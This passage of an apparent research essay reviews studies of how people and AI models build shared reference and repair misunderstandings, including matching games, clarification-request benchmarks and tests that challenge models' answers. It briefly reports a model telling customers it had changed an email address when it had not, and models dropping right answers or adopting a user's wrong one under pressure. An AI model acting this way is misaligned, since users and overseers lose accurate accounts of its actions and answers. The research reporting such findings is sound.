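The checks differ in how much they prove. Naming the trouble is the easiest to imitate, because a system can produce a plausible explanation of an error afterwards. Failing this check is also weak evidence against understanding, because people often correct each other without drawing attention to it. Albert and de Ruiter (2018) discuss an example in *Repair*, in which a salesman uses the right term after a customer has used the wrong one. In one version of the violin conversation, the user made no correction but mentioned pieces of glass, and ChatGPT switched from the violin to the bottle without comment. Pütz and Esposito treat this as a sign that it hadn't identified any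 trouble, but a tactful person might have done the same.

A repair that lasts into later turns is stronger evidence of understanding when the assistant can't easily copy the earlier correction. The assistant can find "Monday" in the transcript while it remains in the model's input, but the new date of Thursday's review isn't there, so the assistant has to apply the person's use of "forward" to a new case. This makes carrying over the hardest of the five to pass by copying. However, "forward" has only two possible directions, so a single success could still be luck. Several requests with different days and wording would reduce that chance.

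An assistant can also apply a correction too broadly. If the same person mentions that the clocks go forward in March, "earlier" would be the wrong reading, because people set their clocks to a later time. An assistant that has understood the person should apply the correction to meetings and appointments, but not to every use of "forward". If it isn't sure how far the correction extends, asking a specific question is better than guessing.

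### Conversations with little repair

One objection is that the best conversations seem to need hardly any repair. Two colleagues who have worked together for years may go a whole morning without correcting each other, and it would be strange to conclude that they share less meaning than two strangers who must keep explaining themselves.

The objection is right that shared meaning doesn't require frequent repair. Two people who interpret nearly everything the same way will have little to correct. Mutual tracking is an ability, and people can have it even if they rarely use it.

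It is harder to tell from a smooth conversation alone whether a person and an AI system share meaning. Albert and de Ruiter say that people treat a lack of evidence of misunderstanding as enough reason to carry on. This need not conflict with Clark and Schaefer's demand for positive evidence of understanding, since a relevant reply already provides some. But a good reason to carry on with a chat may not be enough to conclude that the other party has understood. Albert and de Ruiter point out that a repair has to achieve only apparent understanding for the conversation to resume.

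The absence of repair can also mean that somebody noticed a problem and let it pass. In one of Schegloff's recordings, Betty asks her sister Ann whether Ann's husband, Bud, had gone golfing. Ann thinks the question is about her and explains that she isn't allowed to go boating or play golf. Betty sympathises, then asks about Bud again as if for the first time, without pointing out the misunderstanding. An analyst who counted only explicit corrections would miss both the misunderstanding and the way Betty dealt with it.

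Even when people do act on a problem, they don't always announce it. Förster and colleagues describe an experiment in which one person guided another around a virtual campus through unreliable speech recognition. Much of the speech didn't get through, but the participants seldom said that they hadn't understood. Instead they asked questions about the route, which helped them make progress and fill in what they had missed. A conversation with repairs like these can look smooth because the repairs are also part of the task.

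Dingemanse and colleagues found one repair every 1.4 minutes in conversations between people, but that rate isn't a target for conversations with AI systems. The people they recorded were often eating, playing games or talking over each other, and typing removes many of the difficulties in hearing that contributed to the figure. An assistant that asked a clarifying question every minute and a half would be tiresome, and its questions would be poor evidence of understanding if it asked them even when the message was clear.

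Smooth exchanges can still be good evidence that people interpret messages the same way, as when colleagues keep turning up on the right day after ambiguous messages. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if one of them got the day wrong. A person can usually remember a few earlier mix-ups with a long-standing colleague and how they resolved them. Someone who has used an AI assistant for a week without a visible problem may have no mix-ups to remember, and would learn more from the first misunderstanding than from another week of smooth replies.

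## Running a matching task to see whether shared reference develops

In a matching task, a director describes items and a matcher picks them out. The items have no obvious names, so misunderstandings are common, and each one leaves a record. In ordinary use, a person may wait weeks for an AI assistant to misunderstand them, and may not notice when it does. The partners then go through the same items several more times. If they are building common ground, the later rounds should take less work than the first.

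Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated two students at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each student had an identical set of 12 cards of tangram figures. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order. The other, the matcher, had them in a random order and had to rearrange them to match the director's. The two could talk freely.

### How people arrive at a shared name

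Over the rounds, the students' references became shorter and took fewer turns. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (1992), Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark describe a pair in a similar task who needed 54 words and six turns the first time they dealt with a particular figure, 11 words and two turns the third time, and four words and two turns the sixth time.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the change by arguing that people in conversation work out a phrase together. For example, a speaker gets as far as "That tree has, uh, uh" and the listener supplies "tentworms". They reject what they call the literary model of reference, in which a speaker picks a phrase alone, as if writing for a distant reader. On their account, a four-word name works in round six because the pair agreed in round one on how to see the figure.

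Brennan and Clark (1996) called such an agreement a conceptual pact. Their card-sorting game tested whether speakers choose the simplest expression that will do or the one they have already been using, as the University of Edinburgh's *Common Ground* page explains. Suppose two people sort pictures of several shoes and settle on "the loafer". If the loafer later turns up as the only shoe, "the shoe" would be enough, but people tend to keep saying "the loafer". Names also vary much more between conversations than within them. In one of Brennan and Clark's studies, people in two different conversations had only a 10 per cent chance of choosing the same term for the same common object. So when a pair keeps using one name, the most likely reason is their history together. Researchers still disagree about how closely pacts are tied to one partner, a question that Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016) list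 among the main concerns of later work.

### Setting up the task

The steps below combine features of several recent studies, and anyone with a set of pictures and a chat window could follow them.

1. Choose 12 pictures that are easy to confuse and that people would not all call by the same name, such as unusual baskets. Add six similar pictures for the matcher only, so that nobody can find the last item by elimination.
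2. Show the director the 12 pictures in a numbered order. Show the matcher all 18 in a different arrangement, so that "top left" is no help.
3. Have the director describe one picture at a time while the matcher chooses. Save every message and every choice.
4. Tell both partners which choices were right, either after each choice or at the end of the round.
5. Shuffle both arrangements and repeat with the same partners for five or six rounds.
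6. Run pairs of people, pairs of AI systems, and mixed pairs with the AI system in each role. The pairs of people show how hard the pictures are.

The researcher has to decide whether the partners may converse or whether the director sends one message and the matcher chooses. Single messages are easier to score, but they rule out the joint work, including repair, that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe. Conversation may have little effect on accuracy at first. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) cites a collection of human tangram games in which first-round accuracy was about 80 per cent when the matcher talked with the director and 77 per cent when the matcher stayed silent, which was not a statistically significant difference. Matchers may have spoken up mainly when a description was poor, which would hide some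 of the benefit of talking.

Feedback can replace some of the conversation. If a screen shows that the matcher chose the wrong basket, the partners learn of the misunderstanding without having to notice it themselves. Frequent feedback therefore makes shared names easier to develop, but success is then weaker evidence that the partners can track each other's understanding. Letting the director watch the matcher's choices has a similar effect, since the director can correct a wrong move without the matcher saying anything.

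Testing AI players requires extra precautions. A person remembers the pictures from earlier rounds, but a model has only what is in its input, so the researcher must decide whether to include the old pictures as well as the old messages. The matcher usually indicates its choice by giving the number or letter on a picture, and these labels should change every round. Otherwise a model can learn that a certain phrase goes with the letter F and choose F without looking at the picture. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) shuffled the pictures for their AI listener for this reason in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*.

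Instructions matter for people too. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, left efficiency out of their instructions to avoid suggesting the behaviour they were looking for. Some participants concluded that they had to reword their description every time, and the researchers set aside 35.5 per cent of the speakers for inconsistent wording. It is also better not to tell participants whether their partner is a person. Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made less effort to repair misunderstandings when they believed they were talking to an AI system.

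### What to measure

Four measures are standard: accuracy (the share of items the matcher gets right), the number of words, the number of turns, and lexical overlap, which is the share of words reused between one description of an item and another. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, calculate overlap from content words, leaving out words like "the" and "with":

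overlap in round *i* = (content words shared by the descriptions in rounds *i* − 1 and *i*) ÷ (content words in the description in round *i*)

Other researchers use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words the two descriptions share by the number of distinct words across both. The choice of measure makes a large difference when descriptions get shorter. Suppose a director's first description is "tall round wicker basket, dark handle", which has six content words.

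| Second description | Content words | Overlap by the formula above | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tall round wicker basket, dark handle" | 6 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| "Dark handle" | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| "Tall round wicker basket, dark handle, narrow rim" | 8 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| "Wicker bucket" | 2 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/7 = 0.14 |

A pair with a pact might say "dark handle." The first formula gives this phrase the same score as a word-for-word repetition, while the Jaccard index gives it a third of that score. Overlap figures from studies that used different formulas are therefore not comparable, and neither formula's score means much without the word count.

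The other measures can mislead as well. A director can achieve high accuracy in every round by describing each basket exhaustively. The number of words and turns may fall because the partners understand each other better, but it also falls when someone stops asking questions that never get a useful answer. The evidence is stronger when accuracy rises or stays high while words and turns fall, and the words that remain come from earlier rounds. Even then, researchers need the pseudo-pair control to show that the overlap depends on the partners' shared history.

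### Baskets, with every combination of partners

Zeng and colleagues ran the fullest comparison so far. Their 89 pairs kept the same roles for four rounds and typed freely to each other about the same 12 baskets each time. Of these pairs, 32 were two people, 18 were two AI players, 22 had a human director and an AI matcher, and 17 had an AI director and a human matcher. The AI player was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning setting at "none", so it would answer quickly.

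Pairs of people improved from 80 per cent accuracy to over 90 per cent, and used about 75 fewer words with each round. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for one of the baskets. Another director referred to a basket that had caused trouble as "the one we worked hard on last time".

Pairs of AI players began with higher accuracy, at 92 per cent, but fell to 77 per cent by round four. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds. AI matchers often repeated the director's whole description, while people typed "done" or "got it". With an AI director and a human matcher, accuracy began at 85 per cent and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. With a human director and an AI matcher, accuracy began lower than in any other group and did not improve, although these pairs exchanged the most words.

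Part of the steep fall in accuracy under AI directors came from the director sometimes describing the baskets in the wrong order after the first round. In one transcript, the target was a deep basket with a dark handle, but the director described a basket shaped like a cat's head. The person said "done" and lost the point. They had probably understood the description, so the lost point reflected the director's mistake about its task rather than a failure of communication. An AI matcher also placed the right basket after an AI director described the wrong one, which Zeng and colleagues could not explain. The task therefore needs a second score, alongside accuracy, for whether the matcher's choice fits what the director said.

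Wrong order does not explain everything. In rounds three and four, AI directors paired with people used more and more new words to describe the same baskets. Human matchers who asked questions sometimes seemed to decide that asking was useless and gave up.

### Tangrams, with feedback after every choice

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, found a different pattern. Each pair played 50 turns with ten tangrams, covering every tangram once in each of five blocks. On each turn, the director sent one message, the matcher chose a tangram, and both then saw the target and the choice. The partners then swapped roles. The AI player was GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, which received the same instructions as the people, plus some on how to format its replies. The researchers kept data from 109 human participants, who did not know whether their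 partner was a person.

| | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two AI players | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |
| One of each | 54% to about 70% | About 30 in the last block |

The pairs of GPT-5 copies started poorly but reached 86 per cent in the second block, after one round of feedback. Jones and colleagues conclude that the pairs were building conventions during the game. If the two copies had succeeded only because they already described and interpreted figures alike, they should have done well immediately.

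They may have done so in a way that people could not easily copy, because a model can compare a new description word for word with every earlier one in its input. Once feedback has shown which figure a 58-word description belonged to, a matcher that receives nearly the same words again can look up the answer. This is a working code, like the lanterns in the Boston church, but it does not require the matcher to see the figure as the director does. An experimenter could test whether the matcher sees the figure that way by adding a similar figure late in the game and having the director describe it by comparison with the old one.

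By the last block, the AI pairs' lexical overlap was also about twice that of the human pairs. But Jones and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which gives pairs a lower score when they shorten a description, so the human pairs' score of 0.43 probably understates how faithfully they reused their own words.

Mixed pairs improved only slightly. In human pairs, 68 per cent of descriptions compared the figure to something, such as an ice skater. In AI pairs, 5 per cent of descriptions used only such a comparison, and the rest listed shapes and angles, with or without a comparison. In mixed pairs, the person often proposed a short name that the AI player did not adopt. Most players stayed closer to a description that had worked than to one that had failed, but GPT-5 did not do this when it was directing a person.

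In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to remove the difference in style. In a "humanlike" prompt, they told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its messages very short and shorten them further as the game went on. A figure first described as a "leaping dancer" with a long list of limbs would later be described as just "leaping dancer". The experiment included 32 pairs of people and 39 mixed pairs for each prompt.

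The prompt kept messages in mixed pairs from being longer than those in human pairs, and accuracy improved a little over the ordinary prompt. People also took their partner for a human 59 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. But accuracy and overlap stayed well below the level of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 using the same prompt did very well together, though this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had adjusted the prompt by running games between AI players until the descriptions looked right.

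Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of seeing the figures before they can agree on names for them. "Leaping dancer" helps only a partner who can see the dancer. Two copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to see it in the same place. If Jones and colleagues are right, two different models should also have trouble, and Zeng and colleagues have a little evidence that they do. When they paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy ended at 50 per cent whichever model directed. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the partner, it never rose above 62.5 per cent. However, they ran each combination at most twice, and the Claude pairs did so badly from the first round that difficulty with the task itself may explain their low accuracy.

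### Why AI pairs improved in one study and declined in the other

The two experiments differed in almost everything that might affect a model.

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 10 tangrams | 12 baskets, plus extras for the matcher |
| Roles | Partners alternate | Fixed |
| Conversation | One message, then a choice | Free typed conversation |
| Feedback | After every choice | Between rounds, for human players |
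| What the model receives from earlier rounds | Messages and pictures | Messages only |
| Model and reasoning setting | GPT-5, low | GPT-5.2, none |
| Accuracy of AI pairs | 56% to 99% | 92% to 77% |

Members of both teams worked together to find the cause. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 new sessions between AI players, with baskets, fixed roles and five rounds. Half the sessions used GPT-5.2 and half used GPT-5.5, OpenAI's latest model at the time. Within each half, some directors had prompts to be "concise but informative", and others had prompts requiring one or two words in later rounds.

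The demanding prompt cut the number of words by 63 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 76 per cent for GPT-5.5. By round five, GPT-5.5 used 33 words to identify all 12 baskets, with names such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", and accuracy was 97.5 per cent. Brevity reduced accuracy more for GPT-5.2, which ended at 92.5 per cent. With the milder prompt, both models stayed accurate but wordy, with GPT-5.2 averaging 1,251 words a round and GPT-5.5 averaging 710.

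Zeng, Paige and colleagues conclude that the style of the prompt explains why the earlier studies disagreed. Prompt style does explain when models shorten their descriptions, but it can't explain the difference in accuracy, because the AI pairs in the tangram study had already reached 99 per cent accuracy with an ordinary prompt, and accuracy in the new sessions was high with both prompts.

A better explanation may be what the models could remember. In the first basket study, a model could reread what it had said about the baskets in earlier rounds but could no longer see the pictures. It still had old position numbers and phrases such as "the dark one with the pale band", but nothing tied them to a basket. More of this confusing material built up as the game went on, which fits the mistakes about order. In the new sessions, each earlier round came with its picture and with the right and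 wrong choices marked, and GPT-5.2 no longer showed the steep decline. The researchers also changed several other things, including how the matcher saw its own progress, so the improvement can't be credited to the pictures alone.

The reasoning setting probably mattered too. Working through a problem at length before replying helps with tasks like keeping track of which of 12 similar baskets comes next, and a model with reasoning turned off doesn't do this. In small extra tests of the original task, Zeng, Li and colleagues tried GPT-5.2 with low, medium and high reasoning effort. In the last round, these pairs got 91.7, 91.7 and 100 per cent right, compared with 76.6 per cent for the pairs with reasoning turned off.

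They see no evidence of common ground in these results because accuracy did not rise steadily, but pairs that start with 11 or 12 of 12 baskets right have almost no room to improve. It is more striking that their accuracy did not fall much. Each setting had at most two runs, and one basket changes accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, so the tests can only suggest that low effort caused some of the decline.

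GPT-5's success rate fell in Wang and colleagues' tangram games even though they had set it to high reasoning effort, so more reasoning is not always enough. *TRACE* (2026) reports further evidence against treating rising accuracy as normal for AI pairs, from a study of five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, by Zhao and Conwell (2025). Human pairs improved from 78 to 96 per cent over six rounds of a tangram game, while the AI pairs formed no comparable conventions.

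These results already cover several generations of models. The AI pairs' accuracy changed so much with memory, reasoning and feedback that a low score in one setup is weak evidence of how a newer model would do in another. The gap between human and mixed pairs has had fewer such tests. The follow-up with GPT-5.5 included no people, so it can't show whether a person would have understood "rect picnic".

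### When the director can see the matcher's work

Poelitz and colleagues paired each of 40 people with GPT-4.1 to test the effect of a shared view. A helper could see a target pattern of four pieces, and a worker had to build it by choosing from 24 pieces, many of them similar. Half the people were helpers and half were workers. In half of the pairs, the helper received a picture of the worker's progress whenever the worker reported a move. Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more, which used the same four pieces in new arrangements.

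Pairs with the shared view completed significantly more puzzles correctly. Accuracy did not improve from one puzzle to the next in either condition, even though the pieces stayed the same and the partners should have needed less and less discussion to identify them. The study had ten people in each combination of role and view and scored each puzzle only as right or wrong, so it could have missed a modest improvement, but it would probably have detected one as large as the AI pairs' gain in the tangram study.

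The conversations suggest that one reason for the lack of learning was that the AI worker did not carry corrections over from one puzzle to the next. In one session, a person told the AI worker to place a cream piece and then had to tell it to rotate the piece by 90 degrees, which it did. In the next puzzle, it placed the same piece unrotated, and the person had to correct it again.

Pairs of people talk more when they lose a shared view, but here the total number of words hardly differed. Clarification requests and repairs were rarer without the shared view, even though the pairs made more mistakes. When a person asked "is that right?", an AI helper without the view replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went on to the next step instead of asking them to describe the board.

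People did adapt to GPT-4.1. The AI worker had an identification number for each piece and sometimes mentioned it, and some human helpers started using the numbers in typed instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". This was efficient, and it meets the definition of a conceptual pact in one respect, since the partners had settled on a way to refer to something. But the person did all the adapting, and had to remember the numbers or ask for a list. Anyone measuring overlap should therefore record who introduced each expression and who adopted it.

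### Training models to settle on short names

Vaduguru and colleagues tested whether training could produce the human pattern. They started with Gemma 3, a fairly small open model, and had a speaker model and a listener model play simulated games in which four pictures came up five times each. At every turn, the speaker wrote four descriptions, and the listener guessed from each one. The training then favoured the shortest description that had worked over any that were longer or had failed.

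This procedure compared only descriptions written for the same turn, so it did not reward the speaker for being briefer than in the previous round. A short description could win late in the game because the listener had seen the earlier turns and no longer needed a long one.

The trained speaker then played with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41 per cent shorter and its success rate rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, the messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. By the fourth repetition, people responded 52 per cent faster to its descriptions of photographs.

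The reward had to include both success and brevity. A speaker rewarded only for success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7 per cent during the game. When the researchers rewarded only brevity, an AI listener did little better than guess. Because the model always spoke and the person always listened, the games show that people could learn the model's names, but not whether the model could learn theirs.

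Hua and colleagues instead trained models on examples from 2,000 television scripts, without directly rewarding success or brevity. In each example, a character mentions something in full and later refers to it more briefly. The models learned to prefer the full wording for a first mention and the shorter wording for a repeated one. The researchers then tested them on a word game in which a speaker has to convey a word such as "dustpan" without using it or any part of it. The trained models' messages became up to 26 per cent shorter as the game went on, and the listener, GPT-4o-mini, became more accurate.

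### Whether long descriptions show a lack of shared meaning

Speaking and typing take effort, so people have a reason to shorten their descriptions once shorter ones work. A model has no such reason unless training or a prompt provides one. The results of both kinds of training, and of the demanding prompt, suggest that wordiness depends largely on incentives. A model's failure to shorten its descriptions is therefore weak evidence that it and its partner interpret them differently. Vaduguru and colleagues also found human speakers who kept inventing new, wordy descriptions throughout the game. If their listeners chose the right pictures, speaker and listener evidently understood those descriptions the same way.

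Wang and colleagues point out that the human players in their comparison weren't told to be brief either, and shortened their descriptions anyway. The comparison is therefore a fair test of what happens spontaneously, although the effort was still unequal because the people had to do the talking.

The wordiness is relevant to mutual tracking. Under the principle of least collaborative effort, partners try to reduce the reader's work as well as the writer's. When a matcher has found the same basket three times without trouble, a director who was following the matcher's understanding would have reason to say less. GPT-5.2 kept giving the full description and asking for confirmation. It may have failed to register what the matcher knew, or registered it but had no reason to act on it. Word counts can't distinguish these explanations, but a change in the instructions can. The researcher can tell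 the director that the pair loses one point for every word and twenty for every wrong choice, without saying when or how to shorten the descriptions. A director that tracks its partner should then shorten its descriptions of the baskets the matcher has mastered and keep longer ones for those that still cause trouble.

A lack of pressure to be brief can't fully explain why people and AI systems have trouble with the task together. When the humanlike prompt brought GPT-5's messages down to human length, mixed pairs still made more mistakes than pairs of people. Short names may even have made the mixed pairs do worse on some figures, because a long description gives a partner who sees the figure differently more chances to recognise something.

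Short names don't prove there is a pact, either. A newcomer could probably find the basket that GPT-5.5 called "bunny red eye", since the name describes what anyone can see, but could not find "the one we worked hard on last time". A simple check could be added after the last round, in which the director's final descriptions are given to someone who has the same 18 pictures but has seen none of the conversation.

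Suppose the original matcher chooses correctly with probability 0.95 from "bunny red eye" and the newcomer with probability 0.90. Success is then only about 1.06 times as likely with the shared history as without it, so a correct choice is almost no evidence that the history mattered. With "the one we worked hard on last time", the newcomer has to guess among 18 baskets and succeeds with probability 0.06. If the original matcher succeeds with probability 0.90, success is about 16 times as likely with the shared history. An AI matcher that found the right basket from such a description would have to be using what happened earlier in the game. A person could try this at the end of any long session with an AI by describing something only by what they did with it together.

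## Planting misunderstandings to see whether the system catches them

Someone who wants to know how an AI assistant handles misunderstandings can wait for one to happen, as the shop manager did with "critical", or plant one. A tester who plants one knows where it is and how to correct it, so they can record the misunderstandings that nobody notices, which would go unrecorded in ordinary use.

### Setting up the test

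Suppose an assistant can read a user's contacts and calendar and can send email. The test has six steps.

1. Write requests with a known flaw. Some should be ambiguous, such as "Send the contract to Alex" when the contacts include Alex Kim and Alex Moreno. Others should rest on a false assumption, such as "Cancel Tuesday's dentist appointment" when the dentist is on Wednesday.
2. Write a clear twin for each request, such as "Send the contract to Alex Kim".
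3. Before sending an ambiguous request, toss a coin to decide which reading is the intended one, and write it down. An assistant that guesses will be right about half the time.
4. Send each request in a new chat, without any instruction about asking questions. Record whether the assistant asks, what it asks about and what it then does.
5. Reply to what it did. If it went wrong, correct it. If it was right, question it or offer a false correction in similar words. In some chats, only ask it to double-check, because answers sometimes change without any pressure.
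6. Change the subject, then send a request that depends on the outcome, such as "Ask Alex whether the contract arrived."

The five checks on a repair apply to the assistant's replies. "The dentist is on Tuesday, isn't it?" is a suitable false correction because the assistant can look at the calendar.

Step 4 records actions because an assistant's account of them can be wrong. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that could change a customer's email address. In 20 per cent of the valid cases, Ministral 8B, a small model, told customers that it had made the change when it hadn't.

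It is easy to write a test request that seems ambiguous but has one obvious reading. Suppose a user asks the system to send a contract to Alex, and the user's contacts include a lawyer and a plumber with that name. The user almost certainly means the lawyer, so asking which Alex would waste the user's time. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RegretBench, a test built from existing collections of ambiguous questions. A question was kept only if the ambiguity was visible in its wording, no single reading dominated, and clarifying it would change the answer.

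New questions are safer than old ones because a model may have seen the old ones in training. For *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), annotators chose a type of thing, such as parks, and wrote a question that could apply to any park on a list, such as "When does it open?" Software then added each question to the end of an existing conversation. About three-quarters of these conversations were on a similar topic. The earlier conversation makes the question look more natural, but it may also reveal which park the user means, so somebody should read the result before using it.

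### When a person would ask

A planted ambiguity that the assistant doesn't ask about shouldn't automatically count as a failure, because people don't ask about every ambiguity either. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 Minecraft conversations in which an "architect" tells a "builder" how to arrange coloured blocks. They combined two sets of notes, one marking references that could mean more than one thing and the other marking the builders' questions. Builders asked about gaps in the instructions, such as a block's colour or orientation, but Madge and colleagues found only one ambiguous reference anywhere near the subject of a later clarification question.

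In one conversation, the architect mentioned "the previous one". The builder guessed which block this was, moved the wrong one and asked "like that?" When the researchers gave language models the same conversations up to such points, the models sometimes asked for clarification straight away. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five of the 16 ambiguous references to things in the game world, while the human builders had asked about none.

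This doesn't show that Llama understood the architects better. A misplaced block takes seconds to remove, and the architect can see it, so acting first and checking afterwards was probably the least work for the pair. But nobody can take back a contract sent to the wrong Alex. The tester should therefore decide in advance, for each request, whether a good human assistant would ask, act and mention the assumption, or simply act.

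RegretBench builds the cost of asking into its score for a conversation:

*R* = *U* − *C* − *P*

*U* is 1 if the assistant ends up with the intended meaning and 0 otherwise. *C* grows with the amount of text the assistant writes. *P* adds penalties, such as for asking a question unrelated to the ambiguity or asking one after the meaning is already clear. Ta and colleagues found that models with similar final accuracy could differ substantially in efficiency and in when they stopped asking questions.

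### How rarely models ask

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared GPT-3.5 with people at the same points in conversations. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each of the expert's turns, they gave the model everything said so far and had it write the next message. Its messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than the human ones to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or acknowledge what the other person had said. In the support and charity conversations, it never asked for clarification.

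GPT-3.5 is now outdated, but the study's second measure is still useful. It compares when the model asked with when the human expert asked, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. For clarification requests, the average was 0.23. Two people doing the same task agreed at about 37.5 across the three kinds of message, so even a good listener would not match another's timing closely.

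When the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to ask where necessary, it asked more often but did not get much better at choosing when. In the support conversations, follow-up questions rose from 11 to 42 per cent of its messages, compared with 28 per cent for humans. Clarification requests rose from none to about 1 per cent, but their timing agreed with the human experts' slightly less than chance would predict.

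Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users asked for or offered clarification in 6 per cent of their turns and the models in 2 per cent. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models. Because the clarification figures compare users with assistants, they reflect less badly on the models than they seem to. In a third collection of conversations, people played the assistant and also clarified in only 2 per cent of turns.

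The amount of repair differed more. Users corrected the AI systems in 18 per cent of their turns, but the human assistants in only 3 per cent. The AI systems also gave people more than they had asked for in 45 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for the human assistants. The tasks in the three collections differed, so these figures can't isolate the effect of having an AI partner.

The same study found that users' attempts to fix problems tended to cluster. In the ChatGPT conversations, the probability that a user tried to fix a problem was 0.12 at the start, but 0.30 if they had also done so in their previous turn. For Bing Chat, the figures were 0.08 and 0.32. An early failure is therefore a useful warning of later ones, but it may not cause them, since a vague request or a task beyond the model's ability could produce several failures in a row. To separate these explanations, researchers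 could give the same task in many chats, plant an early misunderstanding in a random half, and compare how later, unrelated requests go.

Shaikh and colleagues also used the ChatGPT conversations to build RIFTS, a test with 1,740 opening requests. For some requests, the right response is to ask for clarification or to follow up, while the rest are controls that need only an answer. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the right kind of response to 96 per cent of the controls but only about 2 per cent of the other requests.

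Those low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the requests. They trained a model to predict how a user would continue, given only the user's first message, and chose the requests it predicted correctly with the most confidence. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this model scored 0.61 overall. One request classed as needing clarification was "What causes tailbone pain?", which many doctors would answer in general terms. Newer models may do better, but a fair comparison would require human judgements of which requests need a clarifying question.

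### Five models and 76,665 challenges

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested what models do when the user doubts their answer. They gave five models 2,511 maths word problems that have an answer and 2,600 that don't. In one of the unanswerable problems, Faye arranges pencils and crayons in rows with −6 crayons in each, and the model has to say how many crayons she has. A model got an unanswerable problem right if it declined to give a number.

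The researchers then continued each of the 25,555 conversations in three ways, which produced 76,665 further responses. In one, they asked only "Are you sure?" In another, they named the answer, as in "Are you sure that 12 is correct?" In the third, they suggested a different answer by asking "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was not the answer to any of the problems.

| Model | Answerable problems right at first | Unanswerable problems right at first | Right answers kept when challenged | Wrong answers corrected when challenged |
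|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98% | 12–24% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97–100% | About 5–10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distill-Llama-70B | 95% | 18% | 57–69% | 62–70% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 85% | 40% | 63–92% | Up to 62% |

The last two columns cover only the answerable problems, and the ranges span the three challenges. Developers have released newer models since, so the table is better evidence of how widely models can differ than of how any current model behaves. GPT-4o and Claude made only about 75 and 50 mistakes on the answerable problems, so their correction rates are imprecise.

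The wording of the challenge greatly affected how often Mistral's model changed its answers. It kept 92 per cent of its right answers when the user named the answer, but only about 63 per cent when the user asked "Are you sure?" or suggested 36. It also replaced 79 per cent of its wrong answers with new wrong ones when the user suggested 36.

Claude was the most easily misled on the unanswerable problems. When the user suggested 36 as the answer, Claude gave that answer to 1,127 of them, roughly 200 times as often as after the other challenges. GPT-4o did not give 36 more often when the user suggested it. Because every suggestion in the study was wrong, a model that ignored all suggestions would have done equally well, so this result does not show that GPT-4o used good judgement.

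### Why the score needs two rates

DeepSeek's model corrected more of its mistakes than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o kept more of its right answers. Testers need to measure both, because a model can score perfectly on either one without considering whether the user is right. It can keep all its right answers by never changing any answer, or accept every valid correction by always agreeing with the user.

Applying Lachenmaier and colleagues' rates to 1,000 answerable problems, with "Are you sure?" after each answer, gives these results:

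| | DeepSeek's model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 950 | 970 |
| Right answers abandoned | 412 | 5 to 8 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 31 to 35 | 2 or 3 |
| Right at the end | About 570 | About 965 |

DeepSeek's model abandons about 12 right answers for every mistake it corrects. It corrects two-thirds of its mistakes, but it has only 50 to correct and 950 right answers to lose. (An appendix to the paper gives its accuracy after the challenges as 37 per cent, averaged over all three, but the rates in the main text imply at least 62 per cent.)

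Asking "Are you sure?" can do more good than harm if the user asks only when an answer looks suspicious. Suppose DeepSeek's model corrects 66 per cent of wrong answers and abandons 43 per cent of right ones. Asking then helps only if the answer has more than about a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. The unanswerable problems show the same effect. The model got 82 per cent of them wrong at first, and asking raised its accuracy to more than 50 per cent.

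The two rates also determine how much a user learns when a model changes its answer. GPT-4o changed 27 or 28 per cent of its wrong answers, usually to another wrong one, but less than 1 per cent of its right ones. A change was more than 30 times as likely if the first answer was wrong, so a user who sees GPT-4o change its answer has reason to distrust both the old answer and the new one. For DeepSeek's model, a change was only 1.4 to 2.3 times as likely if the first answer was wrong, so it is weak evidence about either answer.

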